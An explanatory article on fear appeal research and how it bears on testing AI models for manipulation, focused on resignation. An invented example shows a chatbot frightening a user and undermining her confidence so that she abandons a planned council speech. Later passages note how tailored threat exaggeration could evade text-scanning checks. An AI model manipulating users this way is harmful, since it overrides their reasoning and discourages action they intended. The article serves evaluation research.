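# Measuring fear-based manipulation by AI: what fear appeal research says about testing for resignation

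## What fear appeals and AI persuasion evaluations are

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a danger to influence what people think or do, such as an anti-smoking advert or a flood warning. Psychologists have run experiments on these messages since the early 1950s. AI persuasion evaluations are much newer. In these tests, people talk with a language model, the type of system behind a chatbot, and researchers measure whether the conversation changed what they think or do. Fear appeal research is relevant when the model frightens someone. Fear can push a person to act, but it can also convince them that acting is pointless, and persuasion tests mostly look for movement towards whatever the persuader wants people to believe or do.

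In an invented example, Marta lives on a flood plain. She has read the council's flood maps, believes them, and plans to speak in favour of a new levee at Thursday's meeting. On Tuesday she asks a chatbot to help with the speech and mentions that she shakes in front of a crowd. The chatbot agrees with her about the flood risk and describes what two metres of water does to a house like hers. It adds that councils have usually made up their minds before residents speak, and that a nervous speaker can hurt the cause. Marta would put the chance of a serious flood at 85 out of 100 both before and after the conversation, but she stays at home on Thursday.

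A researcher who asked Marta only about the flood would record no change. But her belief about whether her speech could do any good did change. A test of beliefs might have caught that if someone had thought to ask about it.

### The parts of a fear appeal

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes a typical fear appeal as having two sections. The first presents a threat, which consists of severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to reach the person addressed). The second offers a way to avert the danger and addresses two beliefs about it, response efficacy (that the action would work) and self-efficacy (that one can carry it out). For Marta, severity is the two metres of water and susceptibility is her street on the flood map. Response efficacy is her confidence that residents can get a levee built, and self-efficacy is her confidence that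 she can stand up and speak.

Small changes in wording affect these beliefs separately. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a review of 248 study samples, quotes messages about breast cancer that Siero and colleagues wrote in 1984. Both versions of one message state that one woman in fourteen will develop the disease, but the high-susceptibility version adds, "You also run that risk!" Another message, meant to raise perceived severity, contrasts breast cancer with cancer of the uterus, from which most patients recover.

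Witte remarks that real risk messages often lack the second section. Marta's chatbot argued the opposite of that section instead of just leaving it out. Content telling people that an action does not work, or that they cannot do it, is discouraging efficacy information, which researchers call negative efficacy information. Her case also fits the usual definition of a fear appeal poorly. Witte and Tannenbaum's team both mean messages that frighten people into adopting a recommended action, whereas the chatbot's replies frightened Marta and then steered her away from one. The broader definition given at the start covers both kinds of message, but the experiments mostly tested the first kind, so their results apply to someone like Marta only with some care.

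Depicted fear is how frightening a message's content is, and felt fear is how afraid its reader becomes. The two can differ, since a grim text can bore people. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues gathered, researchers had measured fear directly in only 71, typically just to check that the message had worked as intended. A program that scans a model's replies for appeals to fear also leaves felt fear unmeasured, because it examines only the text.

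### Denial, resignation and other ways of not acting

People who hear about a danger and do nothing may have quite different thoughts and feelings about it. The sentences below are examples of what a neighbour of Marta's might say.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Lowering one's estimate of the threat in order to feel less afraid | "The river has never reached our street and it never will." |
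| Defensive avoidance | Refusing to think about the threat or to take in more information on it | "I skip the flood stories now." |
| Reactance | Rejecting a message because it feels like pressure or manipulation | "They're just trying to scare me into signing something." |
| Fatalism | Believing that the threat is real and that nothing one does will avert it | "The water is coming whatever we do." |
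| Resignation | Fatalism together with giving up action one would otherwise have taken | "The water is coming whatever we do, so I've left the levee campaign." |
| Disengagement | Any withdrawal from action or attention, whatever its cause | "I don't go to the meetings any more." |

Witte's extended parallel process model, a theory of when fear leads to action, separates danger control (dealing with the danger itself) from fear control (dealing only with the unpleasant feeling). Denial, defensive avoidance and reactance all fall under fear control. Fatalism is harder to place, because in Witte's account the thought that "there's nothing I can do" triggers fear control, while Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang (2018), in *Defensive Reactions to Threatening Health Messages*, list fatalism as a defensive reaction alongside denial. It could well be both a reason for giving up and a comfort to people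 who already have.

Fatalism and denial need separate measures. Dillard and colleagues surveyed 849 people about Ebola and 311 about indoor tanning, and found that defensive reactions tend to rise together but are not a single trait. A pooled "defensiveness" score would group people who think a threat is harmless with people who think it is unstoppable.

Whether some of these labels apply also depends on the facts. The Ebola survey left denial out because an American in 2014 who saw virtually no chance of catching the disease was right. Likewise, a person who believes that an unavoidable thing is unavoidable is not mistaken. The best-known case of mistaken fatalism concerns climate change. *I have no future*, an article on climate doomism, argues that the science does not support the view that it is too late, and that the resulting despair undermines action. In *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*,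 a 2025 survey of 1,431 Canadians by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 11 to 12 percent held that climate action no longer matters. Respondents guessed that the share was 42 percent, so casual impressions of how many people have given up are a poor guide.

That survey figure measures fatalism, but some fatalists still act. *Climate futures*, a study of how scientists talk about social collapse, describes two groups who present collapse as unavoidable. One group drops out of collective efforts and prepares for its own survival. The other defends civil disobedience as a duty to future generations, without expecting it to avert anything. Only the first group has resigned in the sense used here, and even its members still act to protect themselves. Resignation means giving up on a particular action, so a test for it has to specify the action beforehand and find people who intended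 to take it.

Inaction alone is weak evidence of resignation. Witte recounts how American health authorities urged 80 million households in 1988 to test for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. Few people responded, mainly because they did not think radon threatened them. They had never planned to test, and they were not in despair. Marta did have a plan, so her staying at home is some evidence of resignation, though a researcher would still have to rule out other reasons, such as a sick child or a change of mind about levees.

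### What evaluators test in a model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, and is usually run before release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the company's procedure. Google first identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each, which it calls "critical capability levels". Before a new frontier model's first outside release, Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to these levels. Its staff try to give the model the extra tools and computing power that someone misusing it would add. Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

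One of those levels, which Google calls exploratory, concerns harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or degrades a person's reasoning, though it is disputed when frightening someone does this. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Read strictly, the "and" in "beliefs and behavior" might exclude Marta's case unless evaluators count her beliefs about efficacy, because her behaviour changed but her belief about the flood did not.

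Evaluators can measure a model's propensity to manipulate as well as its capability. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics such as an appeal to fear or guilt or a false deadline. Manipulative success is how often people change as a result. Suppose evaluators tell a model to talk campaigners out of campaigning, and 30 of 100 drop out, compared with 10 of 100 in a group that never spoke to it. The extra 20 are the model's manipulative success, which is evidence of its capability. If the model also uses discouraging cues in 2 of every 100 replies when it hasn't been told to discourage anyone, that rate is its propensity. Testing directly whether a model can discourage people requires discouraging some of them, whereas a hacking capability can be shown on a test network.

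*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, lists psychological manipulation among the capabilities that evaluators need to draw out and test. It adds that estimating the likelihood of harm also requires measuring propensity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps manipulation on the list and still describes the science of such testing as "not fully mature".

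There is some evidence that these quantities can vary independently. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity for unsafe behaviour. The scores there were highest for cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), which are very different from persuasion, so the finding applies to manipulation only by analogy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, is more directly relevant and found that propensity did not consistently predict manipulative success. Propensity figures are also rather crude. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that most of them aggregate how strongly a tendency shows up, without a formal model like the one capability testing uses to relate ability to difficulty.

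In fear appeal research, "efficacy" means a reader's beliefs about whether an action works and whether they can do it, but Akbulut and colleagues use the word for a model's success in changing people. A model could therefore have high efficacy in their sense by destroying the reader's efficacy in the older sense. Here, "efficacy" always means the reader's beliefs, and "manipulative success" means the model's effect on people.

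Existing tests of AI persuasion look for that effect in one direction. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the experiments, defines persuasion as an attempt to change someone "in a specified direction". It sorts the outcomes into beliefs, attitudes, and intentions or actions. The experiments only occasionally measure real behaviour. A few studies come closer to what Marta's case requires. In one that the survey mentions, users of an AI system reported more self-efficacy about controlling their smartphone use than people who got fixed reminders. Asking the same question after a discouraging conversation could detect a fall in self-efficacy.

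Measuring behaviour helps, but the result needs a suitable comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. In such a test, someone who arrived intending to give and left thinking that charity is useless would look the same as someone who never intended to give and was not persuaded. To detect this change, researchers would need to know what the person had intended, or how much people give when no one has talked to them.

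### Reading the statistics

One standard measure of an effect's size is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average d of 0.29 for fear appeals across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. On a 100-point scale of intention with a standard deviation of 20, that would be a gap of about 6 points. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

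The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measurements move together. If fatalism and hours of campaigning correlated at r = −0.30, more fatalistic people would tend to campaign less, and a straight-line relationship with fatalism would account for 9 percent (0.30 squared) of the variation in hours. The correlation would not show which one causes the other.

For yes-or-no outcomes, papers often give an odds ratio, which is one group's odds divided by another's. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 20 of 100 people attend a meeting after talking with a model, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 50 of 100 people in a comparison group attend, their odds are 50 to 50, or 1. The odds ratio is 0.25 divided by 1, or 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean the groups' odds were the same.

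A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For the meeting example, it runs from about 0.13 to 0.47, well below 1.0, the value that would mean no effect. With the same percentages but only 10 people in each group, the interval would run from 0.03 to 1.8, too wide to tell whether the model had any effect.

All of these figures describe groups, which is a limitation because people can respond to fear in opposite ways. *Beyond crisis and grief*, a 2025 paper on conservation, describes fear as leading either to energised activism or to a passive grief in which people accept the loss. If a message moved half its readers 10 points up a scale of willingness to act and the other half 10 points down, the average change would be zero. This limitation matters more if a model can tell which readers are likely to become less willing to act.

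Marta had given her chatbot such a clue by telling it that she shakes in front of a crowd. Changing a message to fit what one knows about its reader is called tailoring. It raises the questions of whether a model can tailor fear to a person so that the person disengages, and which measurements would show that it had.

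## Theories of why a threat leads to action, denial or fatalism

Most current theories of fear appeals give a large role to people's beliefs about whether they can do something. For example, Marta's nerves in front of a crowd affect whether she thinks she can give her speech. The earliest theories dealt only with how much fear a message arouses.

### Fear as a drive

Psychologists in the early 1950s thought of fear as a drive, an unpleasant state that pushes a person towards whatever relieves it. A film about lung cancer makes a smoker uneasy, the smoker decides to quit, and the unease fades. In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described some of the other ways a frightened audience can get relief. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they found that people avoided thinking about the topic, or became hostile to the communicator and rejected the arguments. People also warded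 off the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the danger. Janis and Feshbach called this third reaction defensive avoidance, a term that also covered what later researchers call denial. They had no category for people who accept the danger and give up.

If fear pushes people both to act and to look away, a moderate amount might persuade best. Janis and his colleagues predicted this pattern, an upside-down U in which moderate fear persuades people better than either mild or intense fear. Under the rival linear model, more fear always persuades better. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that comparing the two models fairly requires at least three levels of fear within one study, because one laboratory's "moderate" message may be another's "low" one. Earlier reviews had included many experiments with only two levels.

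Researchers abandoned drive theories in the 1970s. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, a French version of their review of more than a hundred articles, give two reasons. The upside-down U had too little evidence behind it, and experiments did not support the assumption that people accept a message because doing so reduces their fear. The curve was also too easy to fit after the fact, because a researcher could always say that a failed message had been too frightening.

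### Two processes, then four beliefs

In 1970 Howard Leventhal proposed that a frightening message sets off two processes in people, one to control the danger and one to control their fear. A man on a flood plain might carry his furniture upstairs to protect it and then have a drink to calm down. Because the two processes are separate, fear can accompany protective action without causing it.

Leventhal never specified what determines which process dominates. Critics complained that this made his account impossible to test, and Allen and Witte report that nobody ever tested it explicitly. His account did lead researchers to separate what people feel about a threat from what they think about it.

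Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, published in 1975 and revised in 1983, focuses on how people think about a threat. It introduced the four beliefs that researchers still measure: severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy. According to *When information security depends on font size*, a study of computer warnings, the full theory also says that the threat has to outweigh the rewards of carrying on as before, and the efficacy beliefs have to outweigh the costs of acting. Marta's rewards for staying at home include a quiet evening, and her costs of speaking include possible embarrassment. A persuader could therefore stop her by making the embarrassment seem greater, even if she still thought that the speech would work and that she could get through it.

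Protection motivation theory explains fairly well when a fear appeal succeeds, but Allen and Witte object that it doesn't explain when or how one fails. The theory describes both someone who denies the flood risk and someone who despairs over it as having little motivation to protect themselves. Stephen Sutton's 1982 model went further in the same direction, practically ignoring fear. He proposed that people choose whichever option they estimate has the highest expected value. Experiments gave his model little support.

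### Witte's model, step by step

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, kept Leventhal's two processes and used Rogers's four beliefs to predict which would dominate. In her account, beliefs about threat and efficacy lead people to accept a message, while fear itself leads them to reject it.

A reader first appraises the threat. If it seems trivial or unlikely to reach them, they stop there and the message has no effect. If it seems serious and likely, they become afraid and go on to appraise efficacy, which is whether they can protect themselves. Witte describes this step as weighing efficacy against threat, either deliberately or automatically. When the message doesn't say what to do, people rely on past experience and existing beliefs, so two people can read the same warning and reach opposite conclusions about efficacy.

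As long as perceived efficacy exceeds perceived threat, danger control dominates, and the person thinks about solutions and changes their plans. Fear control dominates once threat exceeds efficacy, at what Witte calls the critical point. People with high perceived efficacy never reach this point, and people with very low perceived efficacy reach it as soon as they notice the threat. People in between cope up to a certain level of threat, after which the danger suddenly seems insurmountable and they stop trying.

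Suppose two of Marta's neighbours, Ravi and Joan, get a leaflet urging them to buy flood boards, panels that slot across a doorway. Before the leaflet arrives, both put the threat at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ravi's efficacy score, on the same scale, is 8 because he saw boards keep the water out of his cousin's kitchen and he is good with tools. Joan's is 5 because she suspects that water would come up through the floor anyway, and she has a bad shoulder.

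| | Threat before | Threat after | Efficacy | Prediction after the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi | 3 | 7 | 8 | Danger control: he orders the boards |
| Joan | 3 | 7 | 5 | Fear control: she puts the leaflet in a drawer and avoids the subject |

The leaflet's photographs raised both neighbours' threat scores by the same amount, but only Joan passed the critical point. A gentler leaflet that raised the scores to 4 might have got both of them to buy boards. Someone who wanted Ravi to give up could leave his view of the flood alone and convince him that boards burst in fast water. If his efficacy score fell from 8 to 5, he would be in the same position as Joan. Marta's chatbot did much the same thing to her.

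The scores in this example make the comparison look easier than it is. Threat and efficacy have no common unit, so it isn't clear how much confidence in flood boards would match a given level of worry about a flood. Witte says only that people compare them "in some subjective manner", and in 1995 she noted that researchers had not yet explored the critical point. If they cannot locate it in advance, they can explain almost any failed message by saying that threat must have exceeded efficacy. The drive theorists had a similar problem with their curve.

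Researchers also disagree on how severity and susceptibility combine into threat. Allen and Witte add them, whereas Roberto, Zhou and Hommadova Lu (2021), in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, multiply them. If a harm would be catastrophic but cannot happen, adding gives a moderate threat and multiplying gives none. Multiplying seems better here, since nobody has a reason to guard against an impossible disaster.

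*Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012) compares Witte's model with a simpler additive model, in which threat and efficacy contribute independently to a message's effect. The two models make different predictions about messages that offer no useful advice. Under the additive model, a frightening message of this kind should still do more good than a mild one, whereas under Witte's model it should do no more good, because people respond to the fear defensively. Pooled studies have tended to favour the additive model.

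Ferrara and colleagues also explain that Witte's model separates people who ignored a recommendation because the message never reached them from those who ignored it because they were controlling their fear. Earlier theorists put both into one "no response" group. Reassurance may not suit either group. Witte recounts that after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, European authorities told people that their own reactors were safe. A poll near two French nuclear stations found that only 11 percent wanted information on the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened.

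Rimal and Real used the same ideas to classify people instead of messages. Their risk perception attitude framework, which Ferrara and colleagues summarise, groups people by their existing beliefs. Those who see a high risk and have low efficacy beliefs make up the "avoidance" group. Joan was not in this group before the leaflet came, but she was closer to it than Ravi was. A persuader who could find out people's efficacy beliefs beforehand would know whom a frightening message was most likely to discourage.

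Witte's model predicts that fatalistic thoughts lead to denial, avoidance or reactance. It does not clearly account for someone who has such thoughts but stays calm, keeps reading about the flood and drops out of the campaign.

Collective action is also hard to classify. Witte gives angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as an example of reactance, and so of fear control. But protests sometimes get reactors closed, which removes the danger. Following Witte's example, a researcher could classify Marta's speech to the council as fear control too, so anyone applying the model to politics has to decide beforehand which actions deal with the danger.

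### Popova's criticisms

*Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news* (2026) describes Witte's model as still the predominant framework in the field, but the evidence for the model's two halves is very uneven. In 2012 Lucy Popova, a health communication researcher, reviewed 29 studies based on the model and concluded that most of its propositions had never been explicitly tested or had mixed support. Roberto and colleagues report that she counted seven studies testing whether fear causes defensive responses, of which two supported the claim, three gave mixed results and two contradicted it.

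Popova also examined Witte's proposition that efficacy beliefs are unrelated to defensive responses. Witte thought that efficacy determines which process dominates, with low efficacy leading to fear control, but that fear drives the defensive responses once fear control has taken over. Three studies supported the proposition, six gave mixed results and four contradicted it.

Roberto and colleagues then tested the model themselves by surveying 164 American college students in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and again 30 days later. The results supported the danger control half of the model. Students who saw a greater threat were more afraid, and those with more fear or higher efficacy beliefs had stronger intentions to keep their distance from others. Those intentions predicted the behavior students reported a month later. The results did not support the fear control half. More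 frightened students were less likely to tune out news about the virus, and fear had no clear relationship with calling the news exaggerated. Students with higher efficacy beliefs were less likely to do either.

Roberto and colleagues suggest that pandemic news was too hard to avoid. They also report that the students rated distancing as easy and effective, at about 4 out of 5 for each. Few of them can have felt helpless, and Witte's model predicts defensiveness mainly in people who do, so the study is a rather weak test of that prediction. A survey of this kind also can't show that fear made students pay attention.

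*Fear appeals and persuasion*, by Maloney, Lapinski and Witte, reviewed the model's record, but it came before Popova's review and so does not answer it. Roberto, who has written about the model with Witte, and his colleagues have since conceded at least part of Popova's point. They conclude that the model's variables "do an inadequate job explaining the fear control process" and that this part of the theory needs refining.

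There is also some doubt about whether defensive reactions stop people from acting. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, gave 230 people in Mexico and Chile one of three versions of a Red Cross health course. One version presented only threats, and the others added advice either before or after the threats. Beliefs, defensiveness and intentions did not differ significantly between the versions. Across all three, people who did not want to think about the diseases had weaker intentions to change their habits. Denial was not linked to weaker intentions, and people with higher efficacy beliefs denied more, although the two-item denial measure was not very reliable. The paper also cites a four-country study in which smokers who reacted more strongly against cigarette warnings were slightly more likely to try to quit.

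A smoker who complains about a warning label may still be absorbing its message. If so, a test that counted every defensive remark as disengagement would overestimate how many people had given up.

### The stage model

Natascha de Hoog, Wolfgang Stroebe and John de Wit built this possibility into a theory. In *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk* (2007), they propose that defensive thinking helps a fear appeal to work. A reader who feels vulnerable to a serious harm wants to be safe, so they first look for flaws in the warning. If the warning still seems sound, the same wish makes them hope that the recommended remedy works, so they judge it generously.

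Das, de Wit and Stroebe, in *Fear Appeals Motivate Acceptance of Action Recommendations*, tested the second part of this in three experiments. They varied how vulnerable participants felt and how severe the risk was, to see whether fear would make people more receptive to advice regardless of how good the arguments for it were. If so, a frightened person might buy flood boards even after a poor sales pitch.

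The stage model also predicts different effects for the two parts of a threat, severity and susceptibility. As Tannenbaum and colleagues summarise it, a message that stresses only severity should improve people's attitudes to the recommended action without changing what they intend or do. A message that stresses only susceptibility should change intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. After reading about ruined houses elsewhere, Joan might agree that flood boards are a good idea but not order any until she believes the water will reach her street.

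The two theories lead to different predictions for a message like the one Marta got. Under Witte's model, frightening her and then attacking her confidence should push her past the critical point. The stage model suggests that fear would make her want to believe in her levee and look for flaws in the chatbot's discouraging remarks. This is an extension of the stage model, because Das and colleagues studied people who had been offered a remedy, not people who had been told the remedy was useless. If the extension is right, fear could make people harder to discourage as long as they still see some reason for hope.

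### When fatalism is a reasonable conclusion

Psychologists mostly treat giving up as a way of coping with fear. Some economists have shown that a person who feels no fear can also give up as the result of a calculation. Michael Kremer explored the idea in 1996, and *Scared Straight or Scared to Death* (Kerwin, 2022) builds on a version that Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin published in 2001.

Take a disease that a person can catch from any of n contacts, with the same chance p each time and each contact independent of the others. The chance of escaping infection at one contact is 1 − p, so the chance of escaping at all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The risk of infection is therefore

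**risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Someone who halves their contacts from 10 to 5 gets very different benefits depending on p.

| Chance per contact (p) | Risk with 10 contacts | Risk with 5 contacts | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 4.7 |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 22.6% | 17.5 |
| 0.13 | 75.2% | 50.2% | 25.0 |
| 0.30 | 97.2% | 83.2% | 14.0 |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 96.9% | 3.0 |

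Caution becomes more worthwhile as a disease becomes more infectious, but only up to a point. Past that point it becomes less worthwhile, because five contacts are nearly as likely to infect the person as ten. If cutting contacts from ten to five lowers the chance of infection by only 3 percentage points, it may not be worth the trouble when avoiding contacts is costly or unpleasant.

Kerwin calculates where this reversal happens for someone who can cut back by any small amount. The tipping point is p = 1 − e^(−1/n), which is 63 percent for one contact, 22 percent for four and about 10 percent for ten. His n includes contacts the person can no longer avoid. These are past contacts, which may already have infected the person without their knowing it, and future ones that are bound to happen, for instance because a condom breaks or a partner insists. People with many such contacts reach the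 tipping point at a lower p.

Kerwin tested the theory in southern Malawi in 2012, where many people greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. Interviewers surveyed 1,503 adults in 70 villages. In half of the villages, they explained that a person who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10 percent chance of catching the virus in a year. One to four months later, people who had heard this were having slightly more sex on average, as one would expect when people learn that a risk is lower than they thought. But among the 10 percent of people who had believed the risk was highest, sexual activity fell by nearly 50 percent. Learning that they could probably still avoid HIV seems to have given them a reason to be careful. The effect was stronger among people who had been more sexually active, which fits Kerwin's point about past contacts.

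Kerwin notes that any rule under which infection comes to seem certain as p rises could produce the same reversal, so the result doesn't show that people do this calculation. His results suggest that they don't use the exact formula. The experiment lowered people's risk beliefs, so it shows fatalism decreasing. The model predicts that fatalism will increase when risk beliefs rise, and Kerwin cites a survey experiment in which people who came to see COVID-19 as more contagious were less willing to keep their distance.

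Kerwin limits this account to conditions that people see as all-or-nothing and incurable, and whose onset they can't observe immediately. Floods fit poorly because each one does new damage and people can tell when one has happened. So does climate change, because its harms come in degrees and preventing some of them is worthwhile even if others are certain. But someone who sees climate change as a single point of no return could still reason like Kerwin's fatalists, and a persuader might encourage that view without mentioning what the person can or can't do.

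Witte's model treats threat and efficacy as separate beliefs, but in Kerwin's account a single belief about p, the risk per contact, determines both. If someone comes to believe that each contact is far more dangerous, the threat grows and the value of avoiding five contacts shrinks. An exaggerated threat could therefore destroy response efficacy even if the message contains no discouraging information about efficacy. An evaluation that searched a chatbot's replies only for remarks like "it won't work" would miss this effect.

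### The pattern each response leaves

Denial and fatalism can both keep Joan from buying flood boards, but she should rate the likelihood of a flood differently in each case. If she denies the danger, her threat belief falls back from 7, perhaps to 2. If she becomes fatalistic, it stays at 7, but her belief that the boards would help or that she could fit them falls. A week later, a score of 2 would look like that of someone who had never taken the flood seriously, so to detect denial, a researcher would need to have asked Joan before she read the leaflet and again soon afterwards.

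The table below is inferred from the theories in this section, not from experimental findings. People will often show a mixture of these patterns.

| Response | Threat belief | Efficacy beliefs | Attitude to the source | Attention to the threat | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger control | High | High | Mostly accepting | Steady or rising | Takes the recommended action or finds another |
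| No response | Low from the start | Not considered | Indifferent | Low from the start | None, and none was planned |
| Denial | Rises, then falls | Low when the threat first registers | May call the message exaggerated | May continue, mostly to find flaws | Stops because it seems unnecessary |
| Defensive avoidance | High when something brings it to mind | Low | Often neutral | Falls sharply | Put off or forgotten |
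| Reactance | May hold steady or fall | May be high or low | Hostile | Shifts to the source's motives | Refuses, or does the opposite |
| Fatalism | Stays high | Low, especially response efficacy | Can be trusting | Can stay high | May continue for other reasons |
| Resignation | Stays high | Low, especially response efficacy | Can be trusting | Can stay high | Gives up an action once intended |

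## What meta-analyses of fear appeals found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers have published about a dozen on fear appeals and similar messages since 1982. Most find that frightening messages persuade people slightly on average. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) cites earlier average effects of between 0.08 and 0.52 (Cohen's d). Researchers disagree about what fear does to people who doubt that they can do anything about the danger, and very few experiments have tried to create that doubt.

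### How much fear appeals persuade people

Tannenbaum and colleagues assembled the largest collection of fear appeal experiments. They screened 430 reports and kept 127, which contained 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. An experiment qualified if one group got a more frightening message than another and the researchers then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The comparison group could get a milder message, a neutral one or none. The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35.

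Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both of these meta-analyses, made the effect sound larger than that. She said in *There is something to fear* (2015), a University of Illinois news article about the research, that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". The team converted odds ratios to d by dividing the natural logarithm of the ratio by 1.81. By the same formula, a d of 0.29 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7. If 20 of every 100 people in the comparison group acted, about 30 of every 100 in the frightened group would, an increase of about half. Albarracín also called the effect small and recommended training people in the skills they need instead of relying on fear alone.

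The average covers a wide range of results. Tannenbaum's team estimated that 85 percent of the variation between samples reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The average d was 0.49 for messages about alcohol and drugs and 0.06 for messages about dental hygiene. The 13 samples on environmental and social topics, the category closest to Marta's levee, averaged 0.24. Messages that asked people to do something once, such as get a vaccination, worked about twice as well as messages that asked for a lasting habit (0.43 against 0.21). Bigsby and Albarracín estimated the share of real variation at only 23 percent, even though their collection overlaps heavily with the earlier one. It is therefore unclear how much the effects of fear appeals really vary.

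Fear appeals frightened people much more than they persuaded them. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, Tannenbaum's team found that the stronger messages raised it by a d of 1.00, more than three times the effect on persuasion. Research on driving shows a similar gap. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments and found a correlation of .64 between getting the threatening message and feeling afraid. For driving safety, Tannenbaum's team found an average persuasive effect of only 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero.

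Most of these figures also combine attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Tannenbaum's team averaged the three into one score per sample, and 170 of the 248 samples had data on only one of them. The separate results for each are less certain. Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but the interval for their effect on behaviour ran from −0.08 to 0.42. Messages that stressed only susceptibility improved intentions and behaviour, as the stage model predicts, but the interval for attitudes, −0.51 to 1.47, was too wide to show whether they improved.

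More recent research has the same weakness. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, covers 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and led people to look for more information. Only one study measured behaviour. In that study, vaccine uptake was the same whether or not health workers' flipcharts about tetanus included frightening material. Researchers therefore know least about behaviour, which is what changed most visibly in Marta's case.

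### Stronger fear and defensive reactions

Tannenbaum's team tested Janis's upside-down U on the 21 samples in which researchers used at least three levels of fear. The difference between high and moderate fear was −0.05, with an interval of −0.34 to 0.24. The team read this as a plateau, at which more fear neither helps nor harms.

That reading fits the average better than it fits the individual samples, which ranged from 1.06 in favour of high fear to −2.58 against it. The −2.58 came from 59 people in a 1965 experiment who had already had the vaccination in question. It is also unclear whether the "high" messages frightened people more than the "moderate" ones, because researchers rarely checked.

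Persuasion may follow a curve as fear increases that comparisons between groups can't detect. Bigsby and Albarracín cite two newer lines of work, by Meczkowski and colleagues and by Shen, which found an upside-down U when they compared the same person at different levels of fear. Suppose Joan is easiest to persuade when her fear is at 3 out of 10 and Ravi when his is at 7. The average of their curves could be nearly flat between those points. A persuader who adjusts a message during a conversation works with one person's curve, and the group average gives little information about where that curve peaks.

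Unlike Tannenbaum's team, Witte and Allen (2000) counted defensive reactions as an outcome in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, the English original of the French article described earlier. The table shows how strongly the intensity of a fear appeal correlated with each outcome, using the correlations from the French version. The last column converts them with the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²), which assumes groups of equal size.

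| Outcome | Correlation with stronger fear appeals (r) | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive reactions | .20 | 0.41 |
| Behaviour | .15 | 0.30 |
| Attitudes | .14 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | .11 | 0.22 |

Stronger messages therefore increased defensiveness at least as much as they increased persuasion. Both can rise because some people become defensive while others are persuaded, or because some people react defensively and still act, as did the smokers who resented cigarette warnings. Defensiveness was a poor predictor of whether someone would ignore the advice. It correlated with acceptance of the message at −.18, so each accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the other.

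The defensive reactions were avoidance, denial and reactance. Someone who believed the warning, kept reading and concluded that nothing would help would have scored low on all three. They would also have scored low on persuasion, and so would have looked like someone the message had not reached. Allen and Witte mention that frightening messages can also make people feel helpless, and that nobody knew how this and other side effects relate to persuasion. Their .20 is good evidence that fear provokes resistance, but it provides very little evidence about resignation.

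They also tested whether some kinds of people respond differently to fear. An anxious temperament made no difference, and in most individual studies neither did age, sex or ethnicity. Allen and Witte concluded that campaigners could generally ignore such traits. Tannenbaum's team found a slightly larger effect in samples with more women, with an increase of about 0.03 for every additional 10 percent. These results suggest that tailoring fear to someone's age or sex would achieve little. But Marta told her chatbot about a specific doubt in her own ability, which is closer to the deciding factor in Witte's model.

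### What efficacy information adds

Theorists have made a weak and a strong claim about frightening messages that say nothing about efficacy. The weak claim is that these messages persuade people less, and the strong claim is that they drive people away from the recommended action.

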